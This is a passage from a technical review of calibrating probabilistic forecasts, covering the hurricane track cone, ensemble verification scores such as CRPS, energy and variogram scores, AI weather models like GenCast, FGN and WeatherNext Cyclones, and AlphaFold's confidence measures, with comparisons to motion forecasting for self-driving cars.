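| 2026 | 72 km | 115 km | 176 km | 248 km | 370 km |

The latest reduction in the size of the Atlantic cone is about 4 to 8% (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The first cones, in 2002, used the average error over ten years, and the two-thirds rule was introduced in 2007.

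Each circle gives a marginal probability for the storm's position at one moment. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2008) also reported that the whole path stayed inside the cone roughly 60 to 70% of the time. The National Hurricane Center (2024) repeated that figure, but the 2026 definition leaves it out.

The whole-track figure is surprisingly high, because the chance of staying inside all eight circles cannot exceed two thirds and is lower if some storms miss only some of the circles. But a storm that moves slowly in the expected direction can be outside its circle at every forecast time and still be inside the cone, so the figure does not count most timing errors. A motion forecaster could not use the same definition, because a car that reaches a junction two seconds later than predicted may meet different traffic there.

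### One size for every storm

The circles are the same size for every storm in a season, although some storms are much easier to forecast than others. In 2017, for example, the cones for Hurricanes Harvey and Irma used identical circles. The National Hurricane Center (2026) notes that errors are usually small in years when most storms follow the trade winds at low latitudes, and can be larger when many storms enter the westerly winds farther north.

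Suppose forecast errors are Gaussian in the plane and typically twice as large for half of all storms (the hard ones) as for the other half (the easy ones). A circle that contains two thirds of all positions then contains about 90% for the easy storms and 44% for the hard ones. A cone built from such circles would have the right coverage on average, but it would be too wide for the easy storms and too narrow for the hard ones, whose paths are the most uncertain.

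Many people also misread the cone. *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half thought the cone showed every possible track. In 2022, the official forecast put Hurricane Ian's landfall near Tampa Bay. Less than 36 hours later, Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, near the cone's right-hand edge, and its storm surge flooded places well outside the cone. The cone describes only the storm's centre, so it would not have covered that flooding even if the track forecast had been perfect.

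### The experimental cone of 2026

In 2026, the center began testing a second cone alongside the usual one. For the new cone, the center splits each forecast error into an along-track part (how far the storm was ahead of or behind the forecast) and a cross-track part (how far it was to the left or right). The new cone uses ellipses instead of circles, with axes based on the 90th percentile of each part. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) invited comments until 30 November 2026.

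Four or five days ahead, most of the error is along the track. A circle large enough to cover these timing errors is wider than necessary at the sides. According to Henson, the 90% cone therefore needs to be only slightly wider and longer than the old one, and Robbie Berg of the center says the change adds more length than width.

The National Hurricane Center (2026) expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Whether it does depends on how the agency combines the two percentiles, which its description does not specify. If the half-axes are simply the two 90th percentiles and the errors are independent and Gaussian, each ellipse contains only about 74% of positions, because a storm must be close to the forecast in both directions at once. Making both axes 30% longer would raise this to 90%. The new cone is still the same size for every storm.

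### Ensembles and how to check them

A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different estimates of the present weather or include random changes to the model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physics-based ensemble, ENS. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can adapt to each storm, because the forecast is more uncertain when the members' predicted tracks are farther apart. The share of members in which an event occurs serves as its probability.

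The simplest check compares spread with error. Spread is the typical distance of the ensemble members from their mean, and error is the typical distance of the outcome from that mean. If the outcome behaves like one more member, the two should match, apart from a small correction for the limited number of members. A ratio of spread to error below 1 indicates overconfidence, and one above 1 indicates underconfidence. Both quantities are averages over many forecasts, so an ensemble whose spread never changed could still have a ratio of 1. Forecasters can therefore group cases by predicted spread, as in the binned check of Levi and colleagues, to see whether wider forecasts have larger errors.

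A rank histogram also tests the shape of the distribution. Suppose three members predict wind speeds of 8, 11 and 13 m/s, and the measured speed is 12 m/s. Two predictions are below the measured speed, so its rank is 3 out of 4. If the outcome behaves like another member, all four ranks are equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks over many days is flat. The table shows what happens when the members and outcomes are Gaussian with the same mean, but the members have the wrong spread.

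| Spread of the members | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct value | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct value | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

An overconfident ensemble produces a U-shaped histogram because outcomes often fall outside the range of its members. An underconfident ensemble produces a hump, and an ensemble that consistently predicts too little wind produces a histogram that slopes up to the right. But a flat histogram does not prove that each forecast is calibrated. If 44% of the forecasts had half the correct spread and the other 56% had twice the correct spread, the U and the hump would cancel.

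Forecasters reduce a whole path or map to a single number, such as the average wind over a region, and rank it, so the rank histogram tests only that number.

### Scores for one number and for many

The main score for a single number is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz = \mathbb E|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

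where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. On its own, it would favour a forecast with all its probability on the median, so the second term gives credit for spread. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

The CRPS is proper and has the same units as the forecast. It cannot fall below zero, so it avoids the problem that parked cars cause for NLL. Reducing the standard deviation of a perfect Gaussian forecast from 1 cm to 1 mm lowers its average CRPS by only half a centimetre.

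The energy score extends the CRPS to several numbers by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between vectors:

$$\text{ES}(F,y) = \mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

For a path, $X$ contains the coordinates at every time step. The score is proper and needs only samples, so it suits forecasters that output paths without a density. If the score is computed from the exact forecast distribution and averaged over unlimited data, any error in that distribution, including a wrong correlation, makes the average worse.

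With limited data, the size of that penalty matters. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) simulated Gaussian data and found that the energy score was weak at distinguishing forecasts with wrong correlations from correct ones. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) responded in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* with a score based on the differences between pairs of numbers:

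$$\text{VS}(F,y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p - \mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p\Bigr)^2 .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ determine how much each pair counts, and a common choice for $p$ is one half. If two temperatures rise and fall together, their difference stays small. A forecast that treats them as independent predicts differences that are too large, and the variogram score penalises this directly.

Two temperatures each have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and their correlation is 0.9. The table shows how much each of three faulty forecasts raises the average score above the correct forecast's.

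| Fault in the forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the temperatures as independent | +4% | +336% |
| Doubles both standard deviations | +16% | +95% |
| Puts both means 1 degree too high | +46% | 0% |

The energy score barely changes when the forecast omits the correlation. The variogram score more than quadruples, but it cannot detect an error that shifts both numbers equally. It is proper, but a wrong forecast can score as well as the correct one, so forecasters need a second score alongside it. In traffic, a variogram score that compared the positions of two cars could detect the broken convoy that Waymo's simulation features miss, but not a forecast that placed both cars 20 m too far along the road.

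These percentages do not show how many forecasts an evaluator needs, because each score also varies by chance from case to case. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with known distributions, introduced specific errors into the forecasts, and measured how reliably each score ranked the true distribution above the flawed forecasts when data were limited. A score's region of reliability is the set of conditions in which it reliably detects a given error. They found serious shortcomings in common evaluation practice. Two traffic forecasters with nearly equal energy scores may therefore differ in how well they represent the links between cars.

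### GenCast: learning whole weather maps

Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ENS. It is a diffusion model that starts with random noise and, given the two previous global weather maps, refines the noise in several passes into the next map. It then uses the new map to predict the one 12 hours later, and repeats this until the forecast covers 15 days. Rerunning the process with fresh noise gives an ensemble of forecasts. GenCast is trained to model the joint distribution of each map, including how the weather in different places is related.

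*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach with a model called FGN (functional generative network). Its training loss is the CRPS of each variable at each location, averaged over the globe, with no term that compares one location with another.

Training works with only two random forecasts at a time. For forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one number, the unbiased estimate of the CRPS is

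$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr) .$$

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer one. If the forecasts are 8 and 12 degrees, an outcome of 11 scores 0 and one of 15 scores 3. The correct distribution has the lowest average score. The network can't always get a low score by spreading its forecasts widely. The two draws are independent, so they often fall on the same side of the outcome, and a wide distribution then puts both of them far away.

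FGN varies its forecasts by feeding 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network, which changes how it computes the entire map. Each set of numbers produces one possible map in a single pass, so FGN is eight times as fast as GenCast. Four separately trained copies of the network represent epistemic uncertainty, and the random numbers represent aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why single-place scores could teach joint structure

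Alet and colleagues acknowledge that a loss on marginals does not guarantee good joint forecasts. Separate models for each town could all have a perfect CRPS and still together predict a random mix of warm and cold towns across a region. They speculate that FGN succeeds because 32 random numbers have to produce all the variation in a map of 87 million values, and the network processes those numbers in the same way at every location. Under these constraints, they suggest, modelling how places vary together may be the easiest way to get all the single-place forecasts right.

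A smaller example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a network has one random number $z$ to vary the temperatures of two neighbouring towns. Adding $z$ to both makes them warm and cool together. Adding it to one and subtracting it from the other gives the same marginals, and so the same CRPS, but one town then always warms when the other cools. Having few random numbers forces the two temperatures to be linked, but doesn't determine how. The shared processing makes them more likely to rise and fall together, because the network tends to respond to $z$ in a similar way for neighbouring towns with similar weather.

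The same tendency could be harmful at a merge, where one car must go and the other must wait. A network that responded to $z$ the same way for both cars would send both or hold both back. Each car would still go half the time, so a CRPS computed separately for each car would not penalise the error. A traffic model built like FGN would have to learn the correct dependence between the cars from how their positions enter the network, and its developers would need to test the cars' predictions jointly to know whether it had.

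Alet and colleagues ran several such tests on forecasts for 2023, using 56 ensemble members. They computed the CRPS of each map's averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, then of the maximum in each area. These scores depend on how the weather in different places varies together. In the two-town example, the average temperature varies as much as each town's if the two temperatures rise and fall together, but stays constant if one rises by as much as the other falls. They also tested quantities that combine two variables, such as wind speed, which depends on the wind's eastward and northward components.

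| Quantity | Average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single locations | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

Better forecasts at each location can also improve scores on regional averages, so the joint results do not by themselves show that FGN captures correlations better. But its regional scores would have been poor if it had treated locations as independent. A smaller version, with a single copy and no training on its own output over several steps, still beat GenCast almost everywhere, so the full model's size and this extra training are unlikely to explain the result.

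FGN's ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1 at all horizons up to 15 days, while GenCast's was slightly worse over the first 5 to 7 days. These results measure calibration at single locations, and the joint structure of FGN's forecasts had visible faults. Some humidity maps contained a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal grid, perhaps because 32 random numbers tie neighbouring points together too rigidly. The researchers also replaced one trained copy after finding in their validation data that its forecasts were unstable.

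### An AI model for hurricanes

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, August 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a hurricane model built on FGN. Ordinary weather maps are too coarse to show a storm's peak winds, so the model also trains on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. The researchers turn each record into extra map layers, one for the probability that a storm's centre is at each point and others for its wind speed and size. This converts features of the whole storm into values at single points, so the model can be trained on them with a CRPS loss.

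On storms from 2023 and 2024, the ensemble mean of Alet and colleagues' model had an average position error of 230 km five days ahead, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. ENS reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the new model gives roughly 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. Alet and colleagues also report that its forecasts of storm intensity and wind-speed probabilities are the best calibrated they know of.

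The model can run 1,000 members instead of the usual 50, which helps with rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of striking a particular city, all 50 members will miss the city in about 60% of forecasts, and the estimated probability will be zero. With 1,000 independent members, this practically never happens.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) also score storm positions with the energy score. Because a storm can dissipate in some ensemble members and survive in others, they compute the score only when at least 30% of members still contain the storm (*Supplementary Information*). The score therefore measures position accuracy only for storms that the model gives at least a 30% chance of still existing. Motion forecasters have a similar problem with pedestrians who leave the scene or disappear behind a truck.

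*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had also beaten the center's official track forecasts that season in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Google announced a successor that month in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). If such models help official forecasts improve quickly, a cone based on five years of errors will be too wide for a while.

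### What weather has that driving lacks

Weather forecasters can verify their work every day. Alet and colleagues compared forecasts started four times a day throughout 2023 with a global record of the weather that followed. The center publishes annual verification reports and a database of its official errors, including those for storms that harmed nobody. The recall reports on self-driving crashes contain no comparable record of stated probabilities and outcomes. Frequent verification still leaves some difficulties, since each storm, like each traffic scene, happens only once. The Shifts weather task also showed that uncertainty estimates must work in new climates and seasons.

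The atmosphere follows known physical laws. ENS, which is based on those laws, gave AI developers a strong probabilistic baseline, and physical models combine scattered measurements into the complete maps used to train the AI models. Physical laws also limit how a car can turn or brake, but they don't determine whether its driver will give way.

Evacuating people in response to a forecast does not change the hurricane's track, so using the forecast does not make past errors a worse guide to future ones. A car's planner, however, acts on a forecast in view of the people whose movements are forecast, and their reactions can invalidate the calibration, as they did in the simulated pedestrian case of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

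Weather forecasters also have more time. FGN takes just under a minute on one specialised chip to produce a 15-day forecast, while a car has to update its forecasts several times a second. But driving researchers have more cases to work with. The Shifts motion dataset alone contains 600,000 scenes, and the cyclone records contain fewer than 5,000 storms.

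## Protein structures: confidence by residue and by pair

A protein is a chain of building blocks, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Protein structure prediction takes the order of the residues and outputs each residue's position in space.

A predicted protein structure, like a predicted trajectory, is a long list of linked continuous numbers, but users of protein predictions routinely receive an estimate of how wrong each part may be. The best-known system is DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, according to *Fold or flop*, an assessment from July 2026. Experiments had determined only about 100,000 different structures by 2021, when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues) described the system's second version. For most proteins, biologists therefore have only AlphaFold's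 own scores for judging which parts of a prediction to trust.

### A score for each residue

The score for a single residue is the pLDDT, short for predicted local distance difference test. It estimates another score, the lDDT, which requires the true structure and works as follows:

1. Find the residue's neighbours, meaning everything within 15 Å of it in the true structure. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)
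2. Compare the distance to each neighbour with the same distance in the prediction.
3. Calculate the share of distances that are off by less than 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100.

If a residue has 20 neighbours and 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances meet the four limits respectively, the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the lDDT is their average, 77.5.

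In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly every human protein. They take a pLDDT above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally correct, and one above 90 to mean that the side chains are usually correct too. Of all residues in human proteins, 58% scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

### Two good halves in the wrong arrangement

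Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a flexible hinge. The prediction gets the shape of each half exactly right but rotates the second half 60° too far around the hinge. A residue in the second half, 25 Å from the hinge, ends up 25 Å from its true position relative to the first half. Its lDDT is still close to 100, because nearly all its neighbours within 15 Å belong to its own half and moved with it. A high pLDDT can therefore be accurate for every residue even when the overall shape is wrong.

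AlphaFold's other measure, the predicted aligned error or PAE, detects this. Lay the predicted structure over the true one so that residue $i$ has the same position and orientation in both, and measure how far residue $j$ is from its true position. As Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, write it, this error is

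$$e_{ij} = \lVert T_{X,i}^{-1} x_j - T_{Y,i}^{-1} y_j \rVert ,$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the predicted and true positions, and $T_{X,i}^{-1}$ and $T_{Y,i}^{-1}$ restate them from the viewpoint of residue $i$ in each structure. The PAE is the expected value of $e_{ij}$. In the example, it should be near zero for two residues in the same half and about 25 Å for residues in different halves. UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* treats values below 5 Å between two parts as a sign that AlphaFold has placed them reliably.

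EMBL-EBI's training page *PAE* gives the example of a human protein that helps cells respond to DNA damage. Its two folded parts appear close together in AlphaFold's predicted structure, but the PAE indicates that their relative position is essentially random.

A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 PAE values, so AlphaFold also condenses them into a single score, the pTM:

$$\text{pTM} = \max_i \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{1+(e_{ij}/d_0)^2}\right] .$$

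The constant $d_0$ depends on the length of the chain and is 6.4 Å for 300 residues. A perfect prediction scores 1. If each half in the example has 150 residues and every residue in the other half is 25 Å off, the score is 0.53. A variant called ipTM scores the relative positions of separate molecules in a complex.

### Learning to predict one's own error

AlphaFold learns both measures as classification problems. During training, it predicts the structure of a protein whose true structure is in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. The training software compares the two and computes the actual lDDT of each residue. A small additional network then assigns a probability to each of a set of bins, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual value. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer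 complex prediction* gives the loss for 50 bins as

$$\mathcal L = -\frac1N \sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{50} \text{lddt}_l^{\,b}\, \log p_l^{\,b} ,$$

where $\text{lddt}_l^{\,b}$ is 1 if the true score of atom $l$ falls in bin $b$ and 0 otherwise. The pLDDT is the average of the predicted distribution. For example, probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for bins centred on 75, 85 and 95 give a pLDDT of 86.

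The aligned error has 64 bins. The first 63 are each 0.5 Å wide, and the last covers every error above 31.5 Å. The loss over bins, like the loss over labels, cannot fall below zero, so easy cases cannot dominate it the way parked cars dominate the NLL of Gaussian forecasters.

This training requires a true structure for every example to provide an error to learn from. Most proteins in the archive have one main shape, which a second laboratory would find again, so the error measures how good the prediction was. Traffic recordings also provide a true outcome for every forecast, and Wiederer and colleagues trained a network on forecast errors in the Shifts data. But these errors also reflect drivers' free choices, so they measure forecast quality less directly.

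Predicted errors also contain less information than a forecast density, because they describe how wrong one answer may be but not what the alternatives are. The forecaster that always predicts a left turn at the T-junction, and is 20 m off in half of all cases, has an expected error of about 10 m, although its actual error is almost never near 10 m. The full set of bin probabilities would show two peaks, near 0 and 20 m, but not that the vehicle turns right when the forecast is wrong. Similarly, a PAE of 25 Å is a reason for biologists not to trust an arrangement, but it does not identify a different one.

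### How well the scores match the errors

On ordinary proteins, AlphaFold's predicted accuracy matches its actual accuracy well. On 10,795 chains newer than its training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation between predicted and actual scores of 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 for pLDDT across 2.76 million residues, which means the score accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between residues. Their fitted line lies almost on the diagonal. Residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an average lDDT of 89, and those with a pLDDT of 50 had an average of 50. *SimpleFold* (2025), a later and simpler protein model, reached a correlation of 0.77. The best vehicle ensemble that Distelzweig and colleagues tested accounted for about 15% of the variation in error, though on a different measure.

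The calibration is specific to the predictor, however. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) corrected a fault in ABB3, a model for antibodies. The predicted structures improved, but the average pLDDT hardly changed because the confidence network had learned to predict the larger errors of the uncorrected model. The scores still ranked residues usefully, but multiplying them by a constant could not fully correct their scale. The study suggests retraining the confidence network on the corrected structures.

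Confidence scores can also rank errors less accurately when structures are unusual. *CalPro* (2026) distorted structures artificially, for example by adding noise or swapping loops, and measured how well several uncertainty scores tracked the resulting errors. The rank correlation was 0.58 for pLDDT, 0.76 for a deep ensemble and 0.83 for the paper's own method, which combines evidential and conformal prediction. These distortions may not resemble AlphaFold's own mistakes, so the size of the gap on real predictions is uncertain.

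A high score also reflects only the kind of accuracy that the network was trained to estimate. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) examined how well AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the small deformation that a mutation causes. Restricting the test to structures with a pLDDT above 90 did not improve the results. AlphaFold can place a residue accurately within its surroundings and still miss a shift of a fraction of an ångström.

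### One shape for proteins that have several

Fold-switching proteins change between two quite different shapes, for instance when they bind another molecule. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, put them at perhaps 4 to 5% of all proteins. Predicting their structure presents the same difficulty as predicting a vehicle's path at a junction with two exits.

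Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins, most or all of which were probably in the training data. In more than 280,000 predictions, AlphaFold produced both shapes for only 32 of the proteins. Of seven others outside the training data, it succeeded for one.

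Selecting predictions by their confidence scores made the results worse. AF-cluster runs AlphaFold 2 on different groups of related sequences to produce more varied shapes. About 30% of its predictions matched neither known shape, but this rose to nearly 70% among the most confident predictions. It found the less common shape for 18 proteins, but only seven of those remained after filtering for high confidence. When Chakravarty and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to judge which of two real shapes was more stable, it was right half the time, no better than chance.

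Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. If the PDB mostly contains one shape of a protein, a high score for that shape can correctly predict a small error, even though the prediction leaves out the other shape. A high score for a shape that nobody has observed is a different fault, because the score itself is probably wrong. Some apparent errors may still be real alternatives. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues note that a few predictions whose pTM was too high looked like plausible alternative shapes of the same protein.

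Generating several samples may not reveal a protein's alternative shapes. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, so it can produce many structures for one input. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes cereblon, a protein that is open by itself and closed when a drug molecule binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples for the unbound protein.

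### Disorder and unfamiliar complexes

Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives them a pLDDT below 50 and draws them as a loose ribbon. On a standard test of disorder prediction, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that pLDDT separated disordered residues from ordered ones with a ROC-AUC of 89.7%, close to specialised methods. But a region with a low score may be disordered, may fold only when it touches another molecule, or may have a fixed shape that AlphaFold failed to find. The score combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as does the width of a traffic forecast.

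AlphaFold 3 sometimes wrongly predicts ordered structure in disordered regions. EMBL-EBI calls such cases "quite rare" and says that their pLDDT is usually well below 50. The review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites 22% of disordered residues, so the rate evidently depends on the proteins examined. The score isn't always low, though. Lee and Porter report that AlphaFold 2 predicts neat coils with high confidence for some repetitive disordered sequences.

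Complexes of several molecules are harder still. Fromm and colleagues generated 200 structures for each of 110 pairings of an antibody with its target, none of them closely similar in sequence to the training data. They scored the predicted contact between the molecules from 0 to 1. A single AlphaFold 3 structure averaged 0.29, the best of 200 averaged 0.52, and the one with the highest confidence averaged 0.37. Selecting by confidence therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain. The gap between the best structure and the most confident one resembles the gap on the Argoverse leaderboard between the closest of six paths and the top-ranked path. Accuracy also fell considerably for complexes whose structure was unlike anything in the training data.

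Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) give similar advice in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, based on a large blind test in 2024. They consider the folding of single protein parts nearly solved, but over 30% of the complexes proved highly difficult. They recommend the confidence scores as a guide, but warn that choosing the best of several models remains a general weakness. Some errors also come with high confidence. Lee and Porter describe work in which AlphaFold 3 and similar models placed a small molecule in the same pocket regardless of which residues the pocket contained.

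### Confidence in relations between road users

A pairwise error estimate would be useful in traffic. Suppose two cars are waiting at a light that may change at any moment, and each car's predicted position in 5 seconds has a standard deviation of 5 m. If their errors have a correlation of 0.98, the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 1 m, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 7 m. A planner needs the gap's uncertainty to merge between the cars. To estimate it, a developer could align each predicted scene with the recorded one on car A, measure the error in car B's position, and train a small network on the binned errors. This would add little computation, unlike an ensemble. The developer would have to retrain the confidence network after every improvement to the forecaster, as the antibody model shows.

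The pairwise error would be less helpful at the merge, where either car may go first and the cars end up 20 m apart. If the forecaster predicts the wrong order, B's position relative to A is off by 40 m, so with equal odds the expected error is 20 m. A reader could tell from this error that the cars' relative position is uncertain, but would need a joint forecast to see that there are two possible orders.

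Biologists can also respond to low confidence in ways that a car cannot. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues hide regions with a pLDDT below 50 in some of their figures, and a laboratory can test a doubtful structure experimentally before anyone relies on it. A car has to plan around every nearby road user within a fraction of a second, including those with the least certain forecasts.
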